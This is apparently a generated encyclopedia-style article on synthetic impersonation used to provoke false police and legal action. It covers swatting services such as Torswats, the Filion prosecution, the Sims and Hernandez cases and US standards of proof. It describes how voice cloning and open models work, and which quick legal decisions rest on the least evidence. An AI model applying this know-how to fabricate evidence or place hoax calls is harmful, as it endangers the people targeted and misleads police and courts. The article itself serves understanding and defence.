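# Synthetic impersonation used to trigger false police and legal action

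## What synthetic impersonation is and what makes the law act on it

Synthetic impersonation is the use of generated speech, images, video or text to pass as a real person, or as a caller or witness who does not exist. Fraudsters use it to get money. Other people use it to deceive police and courts. They play a generated voice to an emergency dispatcher, show police a threatening message that nobody sent, or file a video of a witness who never spoke. If the official who receives the fake believes it, armed officers may go to an address, a person may go to jail, or a judge may sign an order. The fabricator is the person who makes or commissions the fake. The target is the person or institution against whom the fabricator wants the police, a court or an employer to act. Hoax calls and forged letters are much older than AI, and some accusations of AI forgery rest on little evidence, so it matters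 in each case who established that software made the item, and how.

### Three forms and some hard cases

A fabricator can pose as an invented caller, the target, or a witness. An invented caller is a voice on the phone that belongs to no real person and reports an emergency that is not happening. Swatting, which means making a false emergency report to send armed police to a chosen place, often works this way. Prasad (2024), in *Swatting*, points out that such a caller reports an attack supposedly under way rather than making a threat, as someone who phones in a bomb threat does.

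A fabricator can pose as the target to make the target appear to say or write something incriminating, such as a threat left on voicemail. They can also pose as a witness and supply testimony that helps them. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted videos of a supposed witness, which the judge found were made with generative AI. The witness was a real person who appeared in another, authentic exhibit.

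The forms can be combined. A caller who gives the target's name and confesses to a shooting at the target's address is using two of them. The forms differ in whom an investigator can question afterward. A target can deny having sent a message and hand over a phone, and a court can summon a real witness, but if the caller was invented, the investigator has only a phone connection.

Some cases are hard to classify. Synthetic speech is speech produced by software, and a voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. A flat, robotic voice that imitates nobody is not a voice clone, but it still counts as synthetic impersonation if the listener is meant to take it for a person reporting what they saw. But someone who cannot speak and uses a speech program to report a real fire is not impersonating anyone, which is one reason a dispatcher cannot simply hang up on an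 artificial voice.

A fake screenshot of a text conversation, made in an ordinary image editor, is harder to classify. An officer who reads it may be in the same position as one who reads an AI-made screenshot. But no software generated the words or the picture, so it is impersonation but not synthetic. It is also not a deepfake, which is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. Lawmakers have drawn this line in different places. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules of US federal courts, limits its working definition of a deepfake to items made with generative AI. It took advice that a broader term would cast suspicion on harmless items such as security footage sharpened with an AI filter. In the Take It Down Act of 2025, Congress covered forgeries made by any technological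 means, but only intimate images. The editor-made screenshot still matters because it shows what a fabricator could already do without AI, a question that comes up again in the case of Melissa Sims.

Scams that seek only money can also fit the definition of synthetic impersonation. The FBI (2024) warned that criminals clone the voices of relatives to obtain payments, and a later FBI notice describes scammers who pose as FBI staff and use AI-generated videos. These schemes have no target in the sense used here, because the scammer does not want an authority to act against anyone. The victim of such a scam hears the fake directly and can hang up, whereas someone harmed by a fake sent to a dispatcher or a judge may not learn of it until officers arrive.

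### How the media are made

Modern speech generators work much like the language models behind chatbots, but with sound in place of words. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such system. Its tokenizer cuts recorded speech into short slices, 12.5 per second in the faster version, and replaces each slice with sixteen code numbers. One number carries mostly the content of the speech, and the other fifteen carry acoustic detail. A model trained on more than 5 million hours of speech learns which codes go with which text. To produce new speech, the model takes in a text and predicts the codes slice by slice, and a decoder turns them into sound.

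To clone a particular person's voice, the user adds a reference recording. Another component reduces it to a list of numbers describing the speaker, and the model then predicts codes that fit both the text and that description. Three seconds of audio are enough, about the length of a voicemail greeting. If the user also supplies a transcript of the recording, the copy keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. A few seconds of audio don't show how a person chooses words, so the fabricator has to guess. In *Mendones*, the judge noticed odd word choices, missing pauses, and mouth movements that did not match the speech.

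The Qwen system can also create a voice from a written description, so an invented caller does not need even the three seconds. On the developers' own setup, its fastest version starts speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text and generates speech roughly three times as fast as the speech plays, which is fast enough for a live phone call. The Qwen Team released the models for anyone to download, so a fabricator can run them privately, where no company can refuse or log the request. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of another cloning system, acknowledges that their system "may enable impersonation."

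Video generators are also gaining the ability to clone voices. Some produce a clip and its soundtrack from a written description, but until recently users could not choose whose voice spoke. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only a small addition to the network, a fairly short round of further training, and a brief reference recording. In a test with 30 speakers, speaker-recognition programs scored its voices as closer to the originals than those of five dedicated cloning systems. The test did not measure how a spouse or a police officer would judge the same clips.

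Developers build a typical image generator by adding random noise to many pictures and training a model to remove it. The trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt or an existing picture. Using an existing picture helps a fabricator because the room, the furniture and the face are already real. New York's highest court observed in *Matter of M.S.*, a family case decided in February 2026, that most fabricated videos use real details of real places and people and change only what the maker wants changed. One *Mendones* exhibit was a cruder example, in which somebody had pasted a color image of a man into a black-and-white picture from a doorbell camera.

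Message screenshots are the easiest to fabricate. A screenshot is a picture of text in a messaging app's layout, so the fabricator needs only the target's name or number, perhaps a profile photo, and some believable words. A language model can write the words, and can imitate the target's style if given earlier messages. An image generator can make the picture, but an image editor also works, as does sending the messages from a second phone saved under the target's name.

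### What each decision requires

How good a fake has to be depends on what the fabricator wants it to do. The table lists the main decisions in roughly the order they occur.

| Decision | Proof required in the United States | Must officials hear the target first? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending police to an emergency | No fixed standard | No |
| Entering a home to give emergency aid | Objectively reasonable basis for believing someone inside faces serious harm | No |
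| Arrest | Probable cause | No |
| Temporary protective order | Varies by state; in California, "reasonable proof" of past abuse | No |
| Indictment | Probable cause | No |
| Civil judgment | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Yes |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Yes |

Dispatchers have seconds to decide, and many jurisdictions follow the maxim "better safe than sorry." Prasad, an emergency manager who thinks this is a mistake, reports that some police officials favor a full response even after the school named in a call confirms that nothing is wrong.

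Entering a home is a separate legal step. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Case v. Montana* (2026) that police need no warrant to enter a home when they have "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is badly hurt or about to be. This standard requires more than the suspicion that justifies a street stop, but the Court declined to require probable cause. *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case*, from the Congressional Research Service, repeats a point from an earlier ruling that officers do not need "ironclad proof" of a life-threatening injury.

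In *Case*, a woman told police that her ex-boyfriend had threatened suicide on the phone, and that she had then heard a pop and silence. At the house, the officers saw an empty holster and what they took for a suicide note, and nobody answered their shouts. They went in with long guns about 40 minutes after arriving, and one of them shot the man, who recovered. The woman's call was genuine, but a hoax caller could tell the same story, and a house where everyone is asleep would be just as silent. No caller could fake the holster and the note from a distance. The justices relied on both the report and the officers' observations, so the decision leaves open whether a report alone would have justified the entry.

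Arrest requires probable cause. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018), described this as "only a probability or substantial chance of criminal activity" and said that officers need not rule out a suspect's innocent explanation. Open Casebook's *Probable Cause*, a text for law students, ranks the standard below "more likely than not." The police in *Wesby* questioned everyone at a party in a vacant house and phoned both the supposed hostess and the owner before arresting 21 people. However, when a suspect offers an innocent explanation such as "I never sent that message," officers have to weigh how plausible it is but do not have to disprove it by examining a phone.

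A judge can issue a temporary protective order within hours. California Family Code section 6300 allows a judge to restrain a person on "reasonable proof" of past abuse, and the applicant's own sworn statement can be enough. Section 6326 requires the judge to decide a request made without the other side on the day it arrives, or on the next court day if it comes in late. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse, and that judges "will sign every single time." The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted the interview, in which a California judge, Erica Yew, agreed that forged audio could easily lead to such an order. Both judges were describing what could happen, not a case they had seen. In California, a person willing to lie under oath could get an order without a recording,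 but a cloned voice adds weight to an application that a judge might otherwise doubt.

An indictment, the formal charge from a grand jury, usually comes after an arrest but requires no more proof. In *Kaley v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that grand jurors may hear only the prosecutor's side, that hearsay alone can suffice, and that nobody may reopen their finding of probable cause before trial. The defendants argued that a one-sided hearing invites mistakes. The majority replied that a contested hearing would rarely change the result because the standard is so low. Defense lawyers had collected 25 reported hearings on orders freezing a defendant's assets, and the defendant lost 24 outright and the last on appeal. The majority conceded that prosecutors may have dropped their weakest requests before any hearing. The best hope before trial for someone implicated by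 a forged message is therefore usually to persuade the prosecutor.

The required proof rises clearly only at judgment, as does the time available for checking. The default standard in U.S. civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. That suit began in 2017, and the trial judge ruled in March 2021. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of the crime. Canada's standards are much the same. Its police can arrest on reasonable grounds, its civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, and its criminal courts convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Canadian judges have had to explain that last phrase to jurors since a 1997 Supreme Court ruling.

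The decisions that officials make within minutes or a day require the least evidence, and that evidence usually comes from one side. A fabricator who wants to have someone raided by police, jailed overnight or removed from a shared home therefore does not need a fake that would survive a trial. The standard of proof does not rise evenly with the time a decision takes, since an indictment takes longer than an arrest but requires no more proof, and California's "reasonable proof" is hard to compare with probable cause.

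### Acting on a fake and rejecting the genuine

Requiring stronger proof everywhere would not solve this, because officials can err either by acting on a fake or by rejecting real evidence. A standard of proof determines which mistake is the more acceptable risk. Under the preponderance standard, in a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *E.M.D. Sales*, the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion." The criminal standard means accepting that some guilty people will go free. Emergency dispatchers instead risk acting on a fake, and for good reason. If the police in Montana had disbelieved the woman who phoned them, a man who had really shot himself could have bled to death.

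The judge in *Mendones* avoided the first error and dismissed the case as a sanction, but the videos were poor fakes. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to test them.

The second error can benefit people who falsely claim that genuine evidence is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage these people gain from public awareness of fakes the "liar's dividend." *Matter of M.S.* shows how a court can make this error. New York judges held, by four votes to three, that nobody had adequately shown that videos appearing to show an adult sexually abusing a child were genuine. The majority cited the spread of deepfakes and the technical skill of a man who had held the files. One dissenter called this "sheer surmise" because no evidence pointed to forgery. The ruling did not establish that the videos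 were fake, and if they were real, the court excluded recordings of child abuse.

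## Synthetic voices in hoax emergency calls

In February 2023, a caller who sounded like a panicked man phoned an American police department and said he wanted to confess to a crime. He told the operator he had placed explosives inside a local school. When the operator answered, "You did what?!", the caller repeated the sentence word for word, then named Hempstead High School in Dubuque, Iowa, and gave its address. The school locked down, and police searched it and found nothing. Brendan Welsh, a spokesman for the Dubuque police, told Vice that the calls came from "an automated or synthesized voice." This is stronger evidence than exists for most of the calls described below, where the claim that a voice was artificial rests on how it sounded to a journalist or on court papers that give no detail.

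### From the first words to the armed response

A call-taker has to judge a call by the caller's voice, the story and any background noise. In the recordings that Vice reviewed, operators asked the caller for his location, what had happened and his name. Hoax callers tend to choose stories that leave little time for more questions. Steve Bernd of the FBI's Seattle office told Vice that they often describe hostages about to die or bombs about to go off.

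An odd voice is weak evidence of a hoax. People who have just seen a shooting may sound flat, repeat themselves or stop answering, and some people who cannot speak make calls through a speech program. Hoax callers also did not need synthetic speech to hide their voices. The security journalist Brian Krebs noted in *Man Behind Fatal 'Swatting' Gets 20 Years* (Krebs on Security, 2019) that swatters often use relay services meant for people with hearing impairments, as someone did when swatting him in 2013. A dispatcher who rejected every relay call would mostly be rejecting deaf callers.

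Police can check a caller's story more easily than the caller's voice. In FOX 13 Seattle's *'Swatting' threats put dozens of WA schools on lockdown last spring*, Captain Edgar Reinfeld of the Wenatchee police recalled a caller who said he was outside Wenatchee High School with a rifle and was about to kill everyone inside, with shots sounding in the background. But houses surround the school, and "not one other 911 line in the room is lighting up." The police already worked closely with the officers assigned to the district's schools, and they determined in under two minutes that the call was a hoax.

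In December 2022, a hoax caller gave Spokane dispatchers a detailed account of a gunman at Lewis and Clark High School. According to The Spokesman-Review's *School district publicly reviews 'lessons learned' in response to school shooting hoax* (2023), the dispatchers did not phone the school to check because the call appeared to come from there. Less than two minutes after the call, officers ran into the cafeteria with guns drawn. The principal had no idea why they were there. Education Week (2023) reported that police rammed the locked doors of another school after a hoax call.

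A trusted person on site helps a great deal but does not stop the wider response. When someone reported a shooting at Oak Harbor High School, also in Washington State, in February 2023, the school's resource officer was there and found that nothing had happened. According to the Whidbey News-Times article *OHHS was a target in serial swatting case*, the report still drew the city police, the county sheriff, the state patrol, the fire department and ambulances. A medical helicopter took off as a precaution, the emergency room called in extra doctors, and a nearby elementary school locked down too. Local officials later said they were pleased with the speed of the response.

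Unlike a school, a private home has no resource officer or hundreds of potential witnesses to contradict a hoax call, and the caller can describe a crime that neighbors would not have noticed.

Dispatch policy favors sending help because the call-taker knows little and a delay could do serious harm. In *False alarm*, the University of Washington's police explained that officers have to treat threats as real until they know otherwise. Some police officials also worry that making dispatchers ask more questions would slow the response to real emergencies and lead to deaths, according to The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year*. For the victim's side, the same article quotes Patrick Tomlinson, a science fiction author targeted in nearly 50 swatting attempts, who said of his home, "We don't know when the door's going to get kicked in."

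### The Torswats calls

The Hempstead call was one of a series. In April 2023 Vice connected it to Torswats, an account on the messaging app Telegram that advertised hoax calls for sale. The seller charged $75 to close a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting," promising that police would handcuff the victim and search the house. Returning customers got a discount, the price for famous people was negotiable, and customers paid in cryptocurrency.

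Torswats also posted recordings of the calls, apparently as advertising. Vice found at least 35 and judged that all but two used a synthesized voice. Most used the same, very consistent male voice, and several used a female one. The caller could change what the voice said in near real time, and so could answer an operator's questions. That matters more than how natural the voice sounded, because an operator would soon notice a recording that didn't respond to "where are you?"

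The reporters checked Torswats's claims about the effects by comparing the calls with local news reports or looking up the address the caller gave. They identified threats against schools, a shop in Florida selling CBD (a cannabis extract), and homes in Virginia, Massachusetts, Texas, California and elsewhere. Another call targeted SITE Intelligence Group, a company in Bethesda, Maryland, that tracks extremists. The voice on that call claimed to act for a satanic neo-Nazi group, but Vice could not tell whether the call was really linked to the group.

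In Dubuque, authorities charged a 16-year-old boy with making a threat of terrorism, alleging that he had ordered the calls. Welsh said police believed the local student had planned them with someone outside their jurisdiction. When a person with a grudge uses a paid service of this kind, someone else makes the call, so the customer needs no skill with voices.

The seller selected the 35 recordings, and nobody has published a full set. The file names included numbers up to 170, which suggests there were many more calls. Shortly before Vice published its article, Torswats posted a call that they said they had made in their own voice, and added, "Forgot to cut off my laugh at the end." The voice did not sound synthetic to the reporters, who could not confirm whose it was. After the article appeared, Torswats deleted the recordings and announced a break of at least a month.

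Nobody has publicly identified the software. Vice could not determine whether it was an AI tool or some other speech program, and computers could read typed text aloud long before the neural systems described earlier existed. The calls are therefore good evidence of synthetic speech but much weaker evidence of generative AI. They are not evidence of voice cloning, since the reporters heard the same few voices repeatedly and did not describe an imitation of any real person.

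The evidence for other cases from the same period is even weaker. According to a police report that Vice cited, a "computer generated voice" took credit for a hoax call against the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene in August 2022, but that does not show that the hoax call itself used a synthetic voice. In spring 2023, authorities in Pennsylvania blamed "computer-generated" calls for a run of school closures. *Amid a rise in swatting calls* (Charalambous, 2023) also covered the closures for ABC News. Vice could not establish whether Torswats had made the calls.

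### The prosecution of Alan Filion

On January 18, 2024, police in California arrested Alan Filion, a 17-year-old from Lancaster, on Florida state charges over a May 2023 call about a mosque in Sanford. The caller said he was about to commit a mass shooting there, then played the sound of gunfire. About 30 officers went to the mosque and found everyone safe, according to the sheriff's statement quoted in Law&Crime's *Teen serial 'swatter' vowed to commit mass shooting in 'name of Satan'*.

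Federal prosecutors took up the case that October. In November 2024 Filion, then 18, pleaded guilty to four counts of making interstate threats to injure another person. He had been 16 when he made most of the calls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of 'Swatting' Calls*. In his plea agreement he admitted making more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, or around five a week. On February 11, 2025, a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, according to the department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. Prosecutors explained on the department's case page, *United States v. Filion* (2025), that there were too many calls to charge each one.

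The four counts cover four calls:

| Date | Place that received the threat | What the caller claimed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Public high school, western Washington | He had planted bombs throughout the school and would commit a mass shooting |
| May 2023 | Historically Black college or university, northern Florida | Bombs in the walls and ceilings of campus housing would go off in about an hour |
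| May 2023 | Religious institution in Sanford, Florida | He had guns and bombs and would kill everyone he saw |
| July 2023 | Police dispatch number, western Texas | He was a federal officer, had killed his mother and would kill any police who came |

In the Texas call, Filion posed as a senior federal law enforcement officer, gave the officer's real name and home address, and confessed to murder. He also falsely named a 17-year-old student at the Washington high school as the attacker, and in one call claimed to be that student, according to court records quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *California teen who made threats against hundreds of schools*. These calls exposed the school to a police search and the student to possible arrest. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Filion copied the student's voice, so he apparently relied on the name alone.

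The two press releases do not mention Torswats or synthetic speech, so evidence for both has to come from other documents. The evidence linking Filion to the Torswats account is strong. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), lists six aliases for him, including "Torswats," "Torswats V3" and "Nazgul Swattings." An alias in a charging document is only an allegation, but the details match what Vice had found 18 months earlier, before anyone had publicly named a suspect. Court records list Filion's prices as $40 for a gas leak, $50 for a major police response to a house and $75 for closing a school. The arrest affidavit says that he posted recordings of threats made in Iowa, Maryland and several other places, and that one concerned an organization in Bethesda that researches extremism, which is almost certainly SITE.

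The evidence about the voice is less specific. Filion used text-to-speech programs to mask his voice, according to court records reported by The Spokesman-Review. The records as reported do not identify the programs or how many of the 375 calls used them. The crime he admitted, sending a threat across state lines, does not depend on the voice used, so his plea did not require anyone to establish these details. Police did confirm a synthetic voice in the Hempstead call, but it is not among the four charged calls. The Torswats channel and the Iowa recordings link it to Filion. Filion also later had help, including from a man with a foreign accent, so other people made some of the calls.

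Investigators found Filion even though he had masked his voice. While looking into the threats against the Washington high school, they came across comments on a messaging app by someone who claimed responsibility for hoax calls to schools in the state. These comments eventually led them to Filion, according to the Whidbey News-Times, which cites a report in *WIRED*. FBI agents searched his home on July 15, 2023. He told them that envious classmates were probably targeting him because he had graduated early. He then resumed making threats and continued for another six months.

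### Gunfire in the background

Filion ended many of his calls with the sound of automatic gunfire. On May 10 and 11, 2023, he made at least 20 threatening calls to high schools in Washington State, and several schools locked down. The Wenatchee caller also played gunfire, but that call can't safely be attributed to Filion because more than one person was using the same script. The FBI told FOX 13 that it was following leads to Africa in its inquiry into the school hoaxes, and The Washington Post had linked a number of them to internet phone numbers connected to Ethiopia.

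Hoax callers used the sound effect again in August 2025, when a series of calls targeted American universities at the start of the academic year. On August 21, callers reported gunmen at Villanova University in Pennsylvania and at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. Over the following days, similar reports sent police to about a dozen other campuses. In the University of South Carolina hoax, the caller described a shooter in the library, and the call-taker heard what sounded like gunshots. An online group calling itself Purgatory claimed responsibility for some of the calls, but its claim does not prove that it made them.

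Recorded gunfire in a hoax call is fabricated evidence, but playing it takes no AI, and it does not show that the caller's voice was synthetic. The gunfire may well persuade a call-taker more than the voice does, because a frightened caller could be mistaken about what is happening, while shots on the line seem to let the call-taker hear the attack directly.

Speech tools have improved considerably since Filion's calls. A caller typing answers in 2023 probably left gaps before the voice replied. The Qwen system described earlier is fast enough for a live call, and a language model can supply the text, so a caller in late 2026 can avoid both the delay and a recognizably robotic voice. But Filion got armed officers into people's homes without these improvements, so better speech may add less to the success of a single call than one would expect. It could have more effect on the number of calls.

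### Deaths, injuries and counts

The best-known death from swatting followed a call made in an ordinary human voice. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss, in Los Angeles, made a hoax call to Wichita, Kansas, and claimed to have shot his father and to be holding the rest of his family hostage. He gave the address of Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who had no part in the online gaming quarrel behind the call. When Finch came to the door, an officer shot and killed him. Barriss received a 20-year sentence. He had bragged of about 100 hoaxes against schools, according to Krebs on Security's *Serial Swatter "SWAuTistic" Bragged He Hit 100 Schools, 10 Homes* (2018), so hoax calls were possible in large numbers even without synthetic speech.

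In 2020 Mark Herring, a man in his sixties, died of a heart attack in Tennessee after a hoax call led police to surround his home. The people behind the call wanted his Twitter username. The caller was a human accomplice in Britain, and Shane Sonderman, who had helped organize the harassment, went to prison for five years. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the group also sent repeated pizza deliveries and armed police to a man with a desirable Instagram name, and that Sonderman used a dating app to send an unsuspecting stranger to a woman's home with instructions to walk in.

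The outcome of a hoax call depends on the story, on how the police approach, and on luck. Officers at the door don't know what kind of voice the dispatcher heard, so those two deaths do not show that synthetic calls are safer. In Filion's case, officers entered some homes with weapons drawn and detained the people inside. Ashton Connor Garcia, a young man from Bremerton, Washington, made more than 20 hoax calls over the internet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a police commander from Ohio recalled at Garcia's sentencing the terrified face of a 12-year-old girl who was home alone when officers came. In Colorado, officers responding to another of his calls broke down a family's front door to save a woman they believed was bleeding to death. Officers in New Jersey held a man at gunpoint.

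The less visible harm from hoax calls is harder to total. FOX 13 reported that hospitals had paused surgeries to prepare for victims who never came. The Washington Post described a Michigan man who woke at night for weeks after a school hoax, replaying it in his mind.

Nobody seems to have a good count of the calls. Krebs on Security reported in 2018 that the FBI estimated about 400 incidents a year, each costing first responders about $10,000. That figure must now be too low. Filion alone averaged about 265 calls a year, though his total includes threats that may not have brought out armed police. In October 2022 NPR counted 182 schools in 28 states that had received fake threats. The following year The Washington Post used news reports and public records to identify more than 500 schools affected within twelve months, and the University of Washington's police put the number at more than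 250 colleges and 100 high schools over about a year.

These numbers cannot be added together, because some are counts of calls and others of schools, their periods overlap, and one call may appear in several of them. Incidents at schools are also much easier to count than those at homes, because local news covers school lockdowns but usually not hoax calls that target families. None of these figures separates synthetic voices from human ones. The share of swatting calls that use synthetic speech is unknown, and 33 recordings out of 35 on one seller's channel are almost no help in estimating it.

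### What could stop a false call

Caller-location data is the most obvious safeguard. Emergency numbers normally connect callers to the center serving their location, so someone in California who dials 911 will not reach the police in Kansas. As Krebs points out, hoax calls from far away therefore tend to arrive on non-emergency lines. Filion's Texas call came in on a local dispatch number, and Barriss phoned Wichita City Hall, which transferred him to the 911 dispatchers. It should raise suspicion when a man says he is inside a house with a body but has not dialed 911.

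A call to the police's ordinary line does not prove a hoax, however. A mother in another state whose son has just told her that he is going to shoot himself will also phone the local police on that line. The woman in *Case v. Montana* made a similar call, and she was telling the truth. A narrower, more useful test is whether the caller's apparent location fits their story. Even this can mislead, because internet phone services give dispatchers less reliable location data than landlines do. In Spokane, the call's apparent origin made the hoax more convincing.

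Calling back has a similar weakness. Ringing the number that appeared on the screen checks only the phone line, and the hoaxer may answer. Ringing the school, the resource officer or the resident on a number the department already holds is a far better check, and it would have worked at Lewis and Clark. The dispatchers there understandably skipped it because, if there really was a gunman, they already had a caller inside the building. Talk 106.7 reported that schools near Wenatchee avoided a lockdown over another threat because staff and police checked it quickly, while schools in Spokane and Walla Walla locked down. When the call is about a house, the department may not have the resident's number, and a person who says everything is fine may be speaking at gunpoint.

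Training can teach call-takers to notice combinations of signs. A lone caller, gunfire, a confession and a call on the wrong line are much stronger evidence of a hoax together than any one of them is alone. Questioning the caller need not delay the response, because one dispatcher can send officers while another keeps the caller talking. But the training helps only if dispatchers pass their doubts on to the officers heading to the address. Seattle's police have tried to warn officers in advance by letting residents who fear swatting register their address. Officers still go, but they know the resident fears a hoax call.

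Automated screening might catch a careless caller who reuses a synthetic voice. People already recognized the voice in the threat near Wenatchee from other school threats, and the main Torswats voice hardly changed from call to call, so software could compare each new call with a shared library of known hoaxes. But current speech generators can invent a new voice for every call, which would leave the library out of date. Even a detector that identified synthetic speech without error would not show whether an emergency was real. It would flag a genuine caller who relies on a speech program and pass Barriss, who used his own voice. A warning on the call-taker's screen may be worth having, but automatic rejection would be dangerous.

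Whether a dispatcher should send a full response before verifying a call depends on how likely the call is to be real. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting for verification would lead to one death in every twenty genuine emergencies. The two deaths above, spread over ten years at the FBI's old rate of 400 incidents a year, work out to one death for every 2,000 false calls. Counting only lives, it is then better to send everyone at once as long as more than about 1 call in 100 is real. If hoaxes were ten times as deadly, the threshold would still be only about 1 in 11. The inputs are shaky, the one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the terror and the money. Still, the maxim "better safe than sorry," which Prasad criticizes, seems hard to beat if the only choice is between sending a full response and waiting. A call like the one in Wenatchee might fall below the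 threshold, since a real shooting at a school surrounded by houses would be very unlikely to produce only one call.

Police can also send officers at once and let them decide on arrival how to approach. A warning from the dispatcher is most useful here. This approach does little harm if the emergency is real, provided that officers still go in when they hear shots or screams. The response to Filion's Texas call went roughly this way. Police and firefighters first watched the house, where a man had supposedly killed his mother and was waiting to shoot them. A neighbor told them that a law enforcement agent lived there, and the agent, who was at home, invited a senior officer in to see that nobody was dead.

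## Fabricated messages, images and recordings given to police and prosecutors

A fabricated message can fool people for much longer than a hoax emergency call, because it leaves no scene to inspect. The call usually fails once officers reach the address and find nothing wrong. Melissa Sims, a nurse from Naples, Florida, faced a charge based on a text she says she never sent, and prosecutors took eight months to drop the charge.

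### The two arrests of Melissa Sims

Sims herself called the police in November 2024 because, she said, her boyfriend had ransacked her home. In *'No one verified the evidence'*, a report by Pradelli and Mettendorf (2026) for the Philadelphia station WPVI, she said that he then slapped and scratched himself. He told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him, according to a Collier County Sheriff's Office report cited by WFTV, a station in Orlando. Deputies arrested her for battery. Neither account involves a fake message or image, and the deputies had two people's word and, if Sims is right, some scratches that he had made himself.

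A judge released her on bond and ordered her to stay away from him and not speak to him. After that order, someone trying to frame her would need to fabricate much less, because an insulting text is not normally a crime but can be one if a judge has told the sender not to contact the recipient. Under Florida law, someone who willfully breaks a release condition after an arrest for domestic violence commits a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail. Officers must also hold that person until a first court appearance, so even a weak accusation can lead to a night in jail.

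Her ex-boyfriend then accused her of sending him a text that called him names and made disparaging remarks. According to WFTV, officers arrested Sims at the courthouse, where she had come for a hearing in the battery case. WFTV reports that this happened weeks after the first arrest, while Pradelli and Mettendorf say it was several months. "Everything was a screenshot," a Naples woman said in WTXL's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, and she added that nobody could produce the text in its original form. WTXL did not name her, but the details match Sims's case, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379*, an entry in a public catalog of harms linked to AI, lists the WTXL story among its reports on Sims.

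WFTV reported that phone company records later proved the messages were not real. Prosecutors dropped the charge of violating her bond. She had refused a plea deal on the original battery charge, which concerned the fight rather than the messages, and a jury acquitted her of it in December 2025.

Sims also said that a judge had doubted the messages because nobody would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested. This argument is much weaker than the phone records. People under no-contact orders do send angry messages, sometimes within hours, and a court that always accepted the argument could never use a text to prove a breach.

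Accounts of her time in jail differ. Pradelli and Mettendorf report two days, WFTV reports 24 hours, and a Naples Press article excerpted by the AI Incident Database reports two nights in jail over two arrests. All three could be roughly right if WFTV counted only the arrest over the text. In that case, she spent about one night in jail because of the disputed message and the other because of the battery accusation.

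### Whether AI made the text

There is fairly good evidence that Sims did not send the text, but poor evidence that AI produced it. Sims alleges that her ex-boyfriend used AI, and he denies creating the text, according to WTXL. WFTV reported that investigators later determined the evidence "may have been" fabricated with AI. None of these reports identifies a program, a file or an expert who examined the image. The Incident Database lists the system involved as "unknown generative AI technology" and describes the messages as "purportedly" AI-generated.

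Phone records can show that no message went from one number to another at a given time, but not how someone made the screenshot. The content doesn't reveal whether a language model was used either, because an ex-boyfriend could easily write a few insults without one.

The database lists 21 reports, but most trace back to Sims's own account, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent reports would be. Several are copies of the same television stories on other stations' sites, and others are commentaries on those stories. Sims has since campaigned for a law setting standards for AI evidence. Headlines have described the text as an AI deepfake, but nobody has established that it was one.

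The arrest is troubling despite the uncertainty. If the text was fake, officers jailed a woman over an image of a message, when checking either phone might have raised doubts immediately. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, D.C., told Pradelli and Mettendorf that police and prosecutors need to do more checking before they bring charges. That advice would apply equally if the ex-boyfriend had used an old image editor instead of AI. A law that covered only AI-made evidence might not help someone in Sims's position, because she would have to prove that the other person had used AI.

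### An innocent person indicted in Texas

In Sims's case, a prosecutor had to decide whether to pursue a minor charge. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in western Texas (No. 3:25-cr-2384), an informant had given the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment in an earlier case. The informant later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

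The case came to wider notice after the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked federal judges in January 2026 whether litigants in their cases had challenged a recording or picture as a deepfake. One judge mentioned *Hernandez*. The center's researchers then found the court documents and described the case in a March 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

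The researchers found no ruling on the evidence in the innocent person's case. Prosecutors had asked the court to dismiss the case and gave no reason. The details came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant on January 21, 2026. A search of court records for disputes over fake recordings would therefore have found nothing in the innocent person's case. The researchers concluded that such disputes do not always appear in the filings, so counts based on published rulings will miss some.

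Nobody has shown that the informant used generative AI. It is a reasonable suspicion, because the survey defined a deepfake as something made with AI and the judge cited the case in answer to a question about deepfakes. But the memo refers only to "false" and "falsified" evidence. Without AI, an informant could stage a conversation with an accomplice, cut a genuine recording to change its meaning, or attach the wrong name to a real voice. The memo also does not explain how the government discovered that the evidence was false, so it is unclear whether a technical examination, a witness or the informant's own mistake exposed it.

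*Hernandez* shows that a false recording can get through a federal investigation and a grand jury. Informants are well placed to attempt this because investigators expect them to bring recordings of private conversations, and often nobody else present is willing to talk. Since grand jurors may hear only the prosecutor's side, the accused may have no chance to say that the conversation never took place.

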